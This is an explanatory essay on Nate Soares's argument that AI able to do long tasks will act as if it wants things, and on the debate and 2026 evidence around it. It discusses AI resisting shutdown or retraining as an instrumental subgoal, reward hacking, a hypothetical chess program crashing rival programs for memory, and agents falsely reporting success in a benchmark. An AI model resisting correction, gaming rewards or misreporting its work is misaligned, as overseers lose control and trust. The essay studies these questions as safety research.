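# Nate Soares's claim that AI able to do long tasks will act as if it wants things

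## What Soares claimed and how the argument runs

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. He has worked in the field for over a decade, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. On 24 November 2023 he published a short essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. He claims that an AI that gets good at long, obstacle-filled tasks will also behave as if it wants things. If Soares is right, research plans that count on very useful AI without goals are likely to fail, because an AI that useful will also act as if it has goals.

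Soares was answering a taunt aimed at people worried about AI risk. For years, they had expected advanced AI to take the form of agents, meaning systems that choose their actions to bring about some outcome. Two ideas made agents look dangerous. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will have some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training situations but differs from it elsewhere. When large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, arrived, they answered the question and stopped, and didn't seem to pursue any goal. Some people asked when those who had expected agents were going to "update", LessWrong's word for changing one's mind in light of evidence.

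Soares replied that the evidence didn't count against people who expected AI agents. The models of 2023 were poor at long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps in a world that keeps producing surprises. His examples are novel large-scale engineering projects and long book series with lots of foreshadowing. The same models showed little behavior that looked like wanting. Soares considers these two observations "more-or-less the same fact", so people expecting agents should have expected both at that stage. The evidence would count against them if a system could run such an engineering project and still showed no sign of wanting, which he calls "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

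### What "wanting" means here

Soares defines an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He says nothing about feelings or whether the AI's internal workings resemble a human's.

Soares illustrates the claim with a blender, an example he credits loosely to MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples. But suppose someone fills it with oranges and unplugs it, and the blender spits out the oranges, crawls to the pantry, loads itself with apples and plugs itself back in. Talking about the blender's goal then becomes useful, even for someone with no idea how it works. "Target" here means such a goal, an outcome that a system keeps steering towards, whether or not anyone chose it.

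Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. Soares writes that an AI can be only partly goal-oriented, and he expects AIs to steer toward goals more consistently as their performance depends more on making and revising long-term plans.

### The argument, step by step

The post is conversational and doesn't number its steps. Laid out in order, they get very unequal support.

1. Long tasks in the real world throw up obstacles that nobody foresaw. Soares states this and moves on, which is fair enough, since it is nearly part of what "long-horizon" means.
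2. To succeed anyway, a system has to come back to the same target after each obstacle. Most of the post's arguing happens here. A system that wandered off towards something new whenever a plan failed would not reliably hit what it first aimed at. Soares's supporting case is humans, who have wants like eating a good meal or impressing their friends and who keep finding new ways to satisfy them, even after hunters have wiped out a prey animal. That is one species, and the post adds no experiment on AI systems.
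3. Coming back to one target despite obstacles is wanting in the behaviorist sense. This is true by definition.
4. The target need not be the one that the developers trained for. Soares admits to "even less argument" for this step, and what he has is an analogy. Aliens watching early hominids might have concluded that these creatures were trying to maximize their genetic fitness, roughly the spread of their genes. Then humans invented birth control. They had been pursuing warm nights and good company all along, which used to go together with fitness and later came apart from it. Soares thinks an AI's target is "very unlikely" to be exactly what its programmers intended.
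5. A capable system with the wrong target will treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. The post offers this as an inference, in a few sentences.
6. So developers should not build such systems until they know how to give them the right targets. This is the last sentence of the post, and Soares doesn't compare the advice with any alternative.

Soares opens by apologizing for the post's vagueness and says the point seems to him "almost tautological". He is about right for the first three steps. If succeeding at a long task means reaching one outcome despite surprises, then a system that succeeds has, by definition, kept working toward that outcome. This needs no evidence and shouldn't cause much alarm. The alarming claims are that the system will have the wrong target and resist shutdown, and Soares supports these least. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a sharper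 version of this complaint in the comments, saying that the argument shifts between two meanings of "want".

One commenter objected to the birth control story because people were attempting contraception very early (an Egyptian medical papyrus from around 1850 BCE has recipes), so attentive aliens would not have been fooled for long. The main point still holds, since humans still weren't pursuing fitness. But the objection does suggest that a mismatch between a system's real target and the intended one could show up while the system is still fairly weak, which would help anyone trying to catch it.

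MIRI filled in some of the missing reasoning about shutdown in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk that it put on its website in February 2025 and reposted on LessWrong that August. An AI that is trying to get a ball up a hill has the same reason to deal with a person in the way as with a wall in the way. For almost any goal, the AI is likelier to achieve it if it keeps running, so it doesn't need a separate instinct for self-preservation to have a reason to resist shutdown. It also has a reason to resist being retrained towards a new goal, because the new goal scores badly by the standard of the old one. This is instrumental convergence applied to shutdown. The argument explains why such a system would have a reason to resist, but not how strong that reason would be compared with whatever else the system had learned, such as deference to its operators.

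### Why nobody can write the whole plan in advance

Someone might accept that a long project needs constant steering and still ask why the AI has to do it. Perhaps the AI could write a complete plan, which people could check and then carry out. An AI that only answers questions and takes no actions is called an oracle. Many readers see it as the obvious way to make an AI useful without it acting as if it wants things.

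Soares had argued against this in an earlier comment, which the LessWrong user dxu quoted in the discussion of the post. His reason is that reality is too large and chaotic for a full plan to fit anywhere. For example, a plan that could replace someone doing biological experiments would need instructions for every possible result, then for every possible result of the next experiment, and so on.

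Soares describes reasoners as "a way of compressing plans", which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a project takes 12 experiments, each with 10 possible results, and the right next step depends on all the results so far. A plan written in advance would have to cover 10^12, or a trillion, sequences of results. Writing them down at one per second would take about 31,700 years. A reasoner who works on the project as it unfolds has to deal with only the 12 results that actually occur. A thirteenth experiment would make the written plan ten times longer but give the reasoner only one more result to think about.

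Besides the problem of size, he adds that a surprising result often calls for rethinking the whole subject. A plan made in advance would have to include that rethinking for every surprise that could happen, even those that don't.

However, the count depends on how much the branches differ. If the ten results of each experiment fall into two groups, and every result in a group calls for the same next step, the trillion branches shrink to 2^12, or 4,096, which a patient team could write down. Soares allows for something similar when he grants that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer. So the argument applies to tasks whose surprises call for many different responses, and whether a given task is like that is partly an empirical question.

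Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the quoted comment that, instead of planning in advance, one could simply ask the reasoner at each point what a good next action would be. Those answers would steer the project step by step, but it seemed unclear to him that the AI would want the long-run outcome. It might only "want" to give a good answer, or it might want something else.

Soares had already responded to this in an earlier comment, where he listed what an oracle might do when someone asks it for a plan to do something really hard. It might find no plan, or run out of memory and time, in which case it is useless. It might return a plan to run some other reasoner in real time, and then that reasoner needs to be aligned, meaning that its targets have to match what people intend. Or it might ask for a stream of observations and return one action at a time, as Greenblatt proposes.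 In that case, Soares wrote, the "oracle" itself needs aligning, and calling it an oracle only makes people feel better.

Soares shows that asking repeated questions still requires a capable reasoner, and that people often won't be able to tell why it recommends what it does. He doesn't show that the reasoner must carry a target of its own from one question to the next. Greenblatt shows that it might not, but he doesn't establish that a reasoner without one would do the job equally well, and he concedes that efficiency is a reasonable worry.

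### One observation, two reactions

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most useful short reading of the post, though he voted against it in LessWrong's yearly review. In that review, which starts each December, users pick the posts from the previous calendar year that have held up. Byrnes reviewed Soares's essay in December 2024, for the 2023 round.

Byrnes imagines two conversations. In one, people who worry about AI catastrophe are relieved that language models don't seem to be trying hard to accomplish long-horizon goals by themselves. In the other, technologists and investors are annoyed by the same thing, because nobody can yet build an AI that founds and runs a company like Jeff Bezos, and they set out to fix it. Every success for the second group therefore removes some of the first group's reason for relief. Byrnes makes a similar point about creativity. People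 praise an AI for out-of-the-box solutions but complain about reward hacking, which is when it earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

This version assumes much less than the full argument does. It needs no theory of where targets come from, only the premise that companies are paying to remove the limitation that reassured people. Yudkowsky and Soares later gave a small example in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book. They wrote that some AIs had acted a bit lazy and that the companies retrained them to push harder.

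Byrnes still voted strongly against the post. He found it meandering and unclear about what it was arguing against, and thought it offered nothing new to readers who already knew about instrumental convergence, goal misgeneralization and the race to build autonomous agents. He also felt it gave off a "vibe" of proving doom while ignoring the known reasons for hope, and he listed three. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) ranks the post 175th, below the top 50 that made the "Best of LessWrong" selection.

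### The 2025 wording

Soares and MIRI kept the argument anyway. *The Problem* reuses the examples of the book series and the engineering projects, along with the image of reality throwing wrenches into plans, and calls long-horizon problem-solving "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behavior. It also distinguishes skill at anticipating obstacles and adapting to them from a disposition to keep going without getting distracted or losing motivation, which the 2023 post conflated. This is an improvement because a critic can now grant the skill and ask for evidence of the disposition.

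Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later that year. AI Frontiers (2025) summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that building superhuman AI leads, by default, to losing control of it. Chapter 3 makes the argument about wanting. In *Learning to Want*, the chapter's online companion, they write that building AIs able to do "sufficiently impressive things" will "tend to cause" those AIs to want things.

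The companion changes nearly every part of the sentence. It refers to impressive things instead of long-horizon tasks, and to a tendency instead of the near-contradiction of 2023. It Drops the phrase "in the behaviorist sense", though the authors still say they mean behavior and not human-style feelings. Soares originally wrote of one particular outcome reached from many starting points, while the companion describes an AI that reliably steers towards "certain sorts of outcomes" and stays "focused, targeted, and driven". These changes make the claim easier to defend but harder to test, because if an AI did something remarkable without any sign of wanting, a defender could always say that the feat was not impressive enough.

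The new material also explains why training would produce wanting in the first place, which the old argument did not. *The Road to Wanting*, another supplement, starts with a thermostat that holds a house between 70°F and 74°F in all weathers but will run the heater forever if its thermometer sticks at 67°F. It then describes a digger wasp watched by the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre. She dragged a cricket to her burrow and went in to inspect. Each time, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches, and she repeated the whole routine, by his account forty times. A wasp in another colony caught on after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a driver who memorizes the turns between two places with one who learns the street map and can plot new routes. Learning the map generalizes faster, and even partial knowledge of it helps, so evolution or training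 would tend to favor each small step from fixed recipes towards prediction and planning. This is a better argument than the single appeal to human wants, though it supports the claim that training produces planning ability more directly than the claim that the planner will keep one goal for good.

*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* admits more uncertainty than the chapter's headline about which tasks need a driven AI. It asks whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persistence and initiative, and answers "Possibly", since a simple drug might be enough. It says cancer seems more likely to require those traits, though it is hard to be sure. Aging is the only case where it sounds confident that they are needed.

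## Deciding what counts as wanting and which system has it

People arguing under Soares's post often had different systems in mind. A chess engine, a chatbot that answers a question and a program that runs a building project for a year can all be said to reach an outcome despite obstacles, but they need different precautions. Three questions from the comments distinguish these systems better than the word "wanting" does: who can change the target, where the system's boundary lies, and which obstacles the system overcomes.

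### Who can change the target?

Christiano started from something language models could already do in 2023. Someone asks a model how to get X, and it suggests a way. If the person then describes an obstacle, the model suggests a way around it. With tools to carry out its suggestions, the model will often get X, which looks like wanting X by Soares's definition. But if the person types Y instead, the model works on Y.

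Christiano wrote that arguments for AI risk depend on AI having wants that people can't control or test. He accused Soares of "a sleight of hand" that joins two claims using "want" in different senses. The first is that a system which achieves a long-horizon task wanted to achieve it, which is true by definition. The second is that an AI which wants something will undermine its operators' tests and safety measures, which doesn't follow if the operators can redirect the want with a new prompt. Christiano would want to know what a system that is good at getting X does when someone asks it for Y. It might still be serving whatever it served before, or it might just be applying a general skill at predicting consequences to the new request.

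Greenblatt described how a system could pursue long-term goals without the dangerous kind of wanting. In the language-model agents of the time, people wrote the prompts and the scaffold, which is the ordinary software that prompts a model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its actions. They could also read the agent's intermediate goals in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Greenblatt compared the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about longer-term outcomes. The manager chooses each day's work, so the employee can help achieve a long-term result without caring about it.

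He said the comparison would fail if most of an agent's power came from heavy reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, rather than from imitating people or from human engineering. This condition matters more now than in 2023 because developers have made reinforcement learning a standard part of building agents.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, defended Soares. He sees wanting as a spectrum and thinks that suitable prompts, training on human feedback and a scaffold each move a model along it. He agreed that the danger depends on people failing to notice or control what an AI wants, but he didn't want to build that failure into the definition of wanting. He pointed out that Soares's title mentions wanting, not "hidden uncontrollable wanting". In his view, whether the wants will be visible and controllable is a separate question for later.

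Kokotajlo is right about the definition, which lets someone study how persistently a system pursues a target before deciding whether the system is dangerous. But his defense greatly weakens Soares's argument, because a want that anyone can redirect with a new prompt doesn't support the post's warning about shutdown. Christiano's charge therefore holds against the step from wanting to resisting shutdown. The two sides also disagreed less than they appear to in the thread. Greenblatt said that, on Kokotajlo's reading, he would rather show people a post about how language-model agents already achieve goals and would be scary if more competent versions wanted something at odds with humans. Kokotajlo replied that he was already making almost exactly that pitch.

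A commenter said that he could come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that this shows someone can do X without wanting Y, which Soares readily accepts, but the original question was whether anyone can do X without wanting anything at all. The person drafting the plan still wants something, perhaps to win an argument. Bensinger expects an AI that is good enough at answering hard and varied questions to have goals too, and he doubts that "answer questions" would be the main one.

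Soares is right that examples of people planning things they don't want can't show that planning works without wants. But his claim about AI is only a prediction, and the thread gives little support for it beyond the comparison with people. Another commenter noted that a system can explain how to solve a problem without overcoming obstacles to its explaining. For example, the answer stops if someone closes the window halfway through.

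Swapping the prompt is a useful but weak test, because a system with a target of its own might work equally well on the old and new assignments as long as neither interferes with that target. A tester would learn more by giving an agent assignments that undo each other, such as building up a budget and later giving it all away, and checking whether it holds some back.

### Where does the system end?

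Soares briefly gives the example of a chess engine that wins however its opponent moves. He counts this as "a certain type of want-like behavior" because the engine steers the board towards checkmate as though that were its goal.

Logan Zoellner objected that a chess engine won't do anything to stop him if he flips the board over, swaps some pieces or refuses to make its moves for it, because it has no information about the game in the real world. He argued that if the engine counts as wanting to win, then we can't use "wanting" in this sense to predict how AI will behave in the world, and if it doesn't, then AI can make excellent long-term plans without wanting.

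Two other commenters, porby and simon, answered by considering the context in which the engine operates. porby's example is a calculator, which someone could describe as an agent, but not usefully as one with preferences about anything beyond its own calculations. If a larger system uses the calculator to pursue some goal in the world, the calculator is still a tool, but the larger system isn't.

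So the engine wants to win on the board but wants nothing in the room around it. That answers Zoellner's dilemma, but he is right that wanting inside a closed game is poor evidence about behavior outside it. Chess is also a poor test of Soares's claim, which is about tasks full of surprises, because the rules of chess fix everything that can happen. An engine that plans many moves ahead and wants nothing in the room therefore doesn't refute his claim.

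A game-playing program can sometimes affect things outside its game, too. In an older LessWrong debate, a commenter described how a chess program could learn to shut down other programs on its computer without having any move for doing so. Searching future positions takes memory. If heavy memory use happened to crash the other programs and free up resources for a deeper search, training could reward it. The commenter cited a precedent, an evolved tic-tac-toe player that made the board so large that its rivals crashed. Someone replied that a programmer could cap the chess program's memory, but the programmer would have to think of doing that.

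Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that judging whether a system is an agent first requires several choices, starting with where to draw its boundary. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which counts as part of the person wielding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of a learning program could take in the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best strategy can change with the choice. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work. They also call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong when someone has a practical decision to make. For example, a company about to deploy a system can draw the boundary around everything that will run without a person approving it.

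For language models, the answer often depends on which system is being judged. What porby calls a goal-agnostic model is one that nobody can usefully describe as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. By itself, it answers and stops. But a scaffold can keep asking it for the next step towards building a factory, carry out each answer and report back. Trying to put the case for Soares's side fairly, porby granted that the model alone would show no worrying wanting, while the model and scaffold together might. Harder tasks would also give people a reason to let the combined system do more by itself, and it could become dangerous without anyone training a network that has goals. porby doesn't expect this to happen, and thinks there are attractive safer routes along the path.

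Greenblatt gave corporations as another example of a system that reaches long-run goals without its core parts wanting them. A commenter objected that corporations are full of wanting, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Both can be right, because employees can all want to satisfy their bosses without any of them wanting the company's long-run goals.

Others thought the wanting might occur further inside the system. One commenter called language models "far more substrate than they are agents" and suggested that a character simulated by a model could have strong wants even if the model had no preferences about its training. Another worried about oracles, because an oracle designing a working fusion plant would have to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans much as an agent does, perhaps in some kind of internal simulation. The commenter suspected that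 "wants in the behaviorist sense" was the wrong property to examine, because it depends on how the AI connects to the world and not on the thinking behind its answers.

The boundary matters because it determines where people should intervene. Someone can read and delete a target written in the scaffold, but a target that training put into the model will still be there when the model moves to a new scaffold. The behavior of one combined system may not reveal where the target is. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes the general point that outward behavior can mislead about what happens inside a system, and that boundaries are especially fuzzy when one system sits within another. Running the same model in several scaffolds, with different assignments, would help show which tendencies stay with the model.

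### Which obstacles does it overcome?

For a system to count as wanting something, Soares requires it to overcome "a wide variety of obstacles", but he doesn't say which ones. David Johnston argued in the comments that this leaves a gap. If a system achieves a task with a given probability, the obstacles that defeat it can't occur more often than it fails. We can infer little from that probability about whether the system would overcome any particular rare obstacle.

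Suppose an AI manages 1,000 warehouse projects and finishes 950. Nearly all of them run into late deliveries or bad weather, and it copes. In one project, the owners change their minds and try hard to stop the work. If the AI gives in, its success rate is 95.0%. If it fights them and wins, the rate is 95.1%. Nobody could tell from its overall record which it did, so a record of finishing warehouses is weak evidence that an AI could defeat people determined to stop it.

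The gap narrows when the approved task involves determined opponents, as litigation and computer security do, because a high success rate then requires beating people. General skill might also carry over from one kind of obstacle to another. One commenter described the argument that an AI able to handle real-world obstacles to X can also handle safety controls that stand in the way of X, but didn't fully accept it for language models. Johnston's argument allows for such carryover, but means that someone has to test for it separately.

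An AI's motives need testing as well as its ability. In his review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Byrnes pointed out that an AI, like a person, can want to finish a long project and also want to act with integrity and be helpful. If the second want is strong enough, it prevails whenever the two conflict. Such an AI would work through the bad weather but stop when the owners told it to, even if it could outwit them.

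The LessWrong user Noosphere89 raised the more basic problem that any behavior maximizes some expected utility, meaning the average of a numerical score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who has watched the behavior can write a score to fit it, by letting U(h, a) = 1 if the system takes action a after history h, and 0 for every other action. The system then maximizes U, whatever it does. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts the researcher Rohin Shah's version, in which even a creature that just twitches is maximizing some utility function. If "wanting" meant only this, everything would want something, and knowing that a system wants things would not help anyone predict what it will do.

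Soares's definition mostly excludes objects like rocks, because it requires a system to reach the same outcome when circumstances change. A rock rolling down a hill doesn't qualify, since a ledge can stop it. But Abel and colleagues also suggest, as a deliberately silly example, that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock, which it achieves from every starting point. Read literally, Soares's definition would count this rock as wanting something, so it also needs to require that the system could have behaved in ways that made the outcome less likely.

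*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds this condition into a measure of how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives the two directions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A rock also scores 0 because it has no choices to make, as does any system for a goal that its choices can't affect.

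This fits Soares's view that wanting comes in degrees, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean stronger wanting. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, reaching 6.9 for ten left-or-right choices, so a longer task can produce a higher score simply because it gives the observer more choices to predict. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores as high as one that always gets it, though MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign would fix this. The score covers only the situations in the model, so a perfect 0.69 doesn't show whether the mouse would climb a wall or bite someone to get the cheese.

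Anna Salamon, another commenter, doubted that most wants resist change. She has liked food and warmth since birth, but many of her other desires form and dissolve. She compared them to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and stops when they aren't, without ever treating pie-making as a goal to preserve. Someone replied that people open pie shops for money or status, and that those wants do persist. Salamon thinks some wants feel like ends in themselves and still change with experience, as a Go player's sense of an elegant move does. She guessed, without much confidence, that AI is more likely to end up with wants of this kind than with fixed goals.

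If she is right, an AI could overcome every obstacle to a task and then drop the task when it stopped being worthwhile. The reply to her still matters, because a pie shop can close while its owner keeps trying to make money in other ways. Cancelling a task halfway through would show whether an AI stops pursuing it, and watching what the AI does next would give some sign of whether the task served a longer-lasting goal.

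The table applies the three questions to four kinds of system. Its entries for oracles and for agents trained by reinforcement learning are the least certain, because they depend on what training has produced.

| System | Who can change the target? | Where is the wanting? | Which obstacles does it overcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Its programmers, by changing what counts as a win | In the engine, but only within the game | The opponent's moves, but not an overturned board |
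| Oracle | Whoever asks the next question, unless it has a lasting target of its own | Perhaps nowhere, or in the oracle together with the people who act on its answers | Those it foresees in its answer; people have to deal with the rest |
| Prompted agent | Whoever writes the prompt and the scaffold | In the model and scaffold together, even if not in the model alone | Those it can notice and get around with its tools |
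| Agent trained by reinforcement on long tasks | Users can change the assignment, but removing a target learned in training may take retraining | Possibly in the model itself, in which case it follows the model into a new scaffold | Those common in training; resistance to cancellation or shutdown needs its own test |

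## Turning the claim into predictions and checking them

The day after Soares published his post, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked him in the comments for predictions that could turn out false and that rival views wouldn't share. Developers would soon be tuning AIs for long tasks, so results would come quickly. Turner then offered his own predictions, with a deadline of 1 December 2025.

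Turner's main prediction used Soares's example of long books with foreshadowing. He gave a 70% chance that AIs would write novels that win at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from a typical American bookstore. If that happened, he was 85% confident that an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time, could do it. Together, these imply a 59.5% chance of good novels from an AI that tool-like and a 10.5% chance of good novels that need something less tool-like, the outcome that would have favored Soares. The remaining 30% was for no good novels by the deadline, which would have favored neither side.

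Nobody seems to have published a blind test of full-length AI novels against bookstore ones, so the bet is unresolved. It would have been a weak test of Soares's claim anyway. Christiano pointed out that a human or an AI can produce foreshadowing by deciding what will happen, writing it down, and then writing the story with hints. The author can look up the planned events in the notes, and little unexpected happens during the writing.

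Turner also predicted that by the deadline someone would have offered a new defense of MIRI's views and that a range of people still wouldn't have changed their minds. The 2025 book and its web supplements arguably count as the new defense, but that is evidence about the debaters rather than AI.

### What does "tool-like" mean?

Kokotajlo objected that Turner had put numbers on everything except the point in dispute, which was whether an AI that writes good novels would still be as tool-like as GPT-4. Turner hadn't said how to measure that. The LessWrong user aysja agreed and doubted anyone could measure it yet. She compared the line between tool and agent to the one between non-life and life, and thought researchers would need many more scientific insights before they could make predictions this precise.

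Turner replied that a bet doesn't need a formal boundary. People could judge it by loose criteria and leave it unresolved if the result was unclear. They could also ask AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. He then asked what Soares was seeing when he decided that GPT models didn't do much wanting, if nobody knows what wanting would look like.

Turner's argument is stronger. Soares had already treated the lack of wanting in 2023's models as an observation, so he can't consistently claim that wanting is too obscure to observe. A poll would have measured only impressions, but repeating it every year would have shown whether those impressions changed as the models improved.

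porby proposed something closer to a measurement. Besides lacking unconditional preferences about the outside world, a tool-like model should have a negligible chance of acting as a strong optimizer that resists correction when someone samples its behavior at random. porby thought that most language models trained only to predict varied text came close to meeting both conditions, while agents trained on sparse or distant rewards did not. That makes the training method a better guide to wanting than the length of the task.

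### Christiano's question and his rival account

Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI wouldn't be able to do before it wanted things, and to say when he would change his mind if AI did the task without wanting things. He also asked whether an individual human could do the task. Christiano suspected that the answer would be something like going to the moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster. The 2025 supplement comes closest to a later answer, but it sounds confident only about curing aging, which doesn't help anyone who wants a test soon.

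Christiano also expects more powerful AIs to want things, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that scores highly across a broad range of tasks may come to want reward, or something correlated with it. On this view, the wanting comes from how developers selected the system, and being able to finish a long task doesn't by itself require wanting anything.

Soares's and Christiano's accounts are hard to separate because developers train agents for long tasks partly by rewarding success, so ability and exposure to reward rise together. An agent that starts to show wants would fit both accounts. The best clue is what it wants, since Christiano named a likely target in advance, while Soares said only that the target probably wouldn't be the one developers intended. Turner's view is easier to distinguish from both. He expected most real-world agency to come from a scaffold that prompts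 the model to plan, criticize the plan, carry it out and review the result, rather than from the model itself.

### How long a task can agents finish?

The standard measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, runs each AI agent six times on each one, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The horizon measures difficulty, and the agents usually finish much faster than people do.

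Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best measured horizon rose early in 2026 from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR followed with a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

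The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons' actual lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

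These tasks are partly long-horizon in Soares's sense. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and its typical long task is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. But METR designed its standard tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and agents do worse on work that lacks these features. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates of METR's 80% horizon based on benchmark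 scores are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI finds in its internal work.

Soares's claim becomes testable as AI gets better at long tasks. In 2023 he could explain why AI didn't act as if it wanted things by saying that it couldn't yet do long tasks. That explanation is much weaker for a model that can do a week's work. The improvement alone doesn't favor Soares, Turner or Christiano, since none of them expected AI to stay bad at long tasks.

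### Does doing better on long tasks take more wanting?

An agent could get better at long tasks just by making fewer mistakes, without any change in its goals. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that agents have some small chance of failing at each step. With a 1% chance of failing at each step, an agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If the chance falls to 0.1%, it completes them about 90% of the time.

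METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, helped by better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is close to what Soares says long tasks require.

In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues tried to measure such abilities separately. They suspected that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before success on long tasks, and built small, automatically generated tests for them. Scores on a simple adaptability test drawn from developmental psychology correlated with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, at r = 0.95. A linear fit to the adaptability scores would therefore account for about 90% (0.95²) of the variation in the repair scores.

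That number is striking for a test that takes so little effort, but the results are preliminary and the predictions have large error bars. Models that are better at one thing also tend to be better at most others, so the correlation could be high even if adaptability isn't the cause. The result gives some support to Soares's premise that long tasks take adaptability. It doesn't favor his view over Turner's or Christiano's, because an agent can adapt skilfully while pursuing whatever goal the user typed.

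*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents on tasks of 5 to 15 steps in one codebase, with each step building on the agent's own earlier code. Nine leading models made four attempts at each of 69 tasks. They often passed single steps but seldom finished a whole task. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. A system that strongly wanted working software wouldn't behave this way. The behavior could fit Christiano's account if training rewarded work that looked finished, but careless checking explains it just as well.

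### When models fail, do they fail consistently?

If an AI were pursuing a wrong goal, its errors should lean the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question. They split the error on each question into two parts:

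error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when every error is inconsistent.

Suppose two agents each attempt a software repair 30 times, and two tests, A and B, check each attempt. A pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, so an attempt that passes both tests scores (1, 1).

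- The first agent always passes A and always fails B. Its average is (1, 0), so its bias² is (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5. Its variance is 0, and its error-incoherence is 0/0.5 = 0.
- The second agent passes each test in 15 attempts out of 30. Its average is (0.5, 0.5), so its bias² is (0.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.25. Its variance is also 0.25, and its error-incoherence is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

Both agents have the same total error, 0.5, but only the first fails in a predictable way.

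Hägele and colleagues found that errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts had less consistent errors even though their accuracy was similar. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. Larger models didn't reliably make more consistent errors. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

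The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For the models they tested, this supports Turner and Christiano over anyone who expected a strong hidden goal to explain most errors.

It is weaker evidence against Soares's actual claim, which concerns systems that succeed. An agent that fails differently each time isn't reaching one outcome despite obstacles, so Soares would say it lacks both the ability and the wanting. The measure excludes successful runs, where he expects wanting to show up. It can't identify a goal in the failures either. The first agent in the example may fail test B every time only because it doesn't understand part of the code. The models are also well behind those of late 2026.

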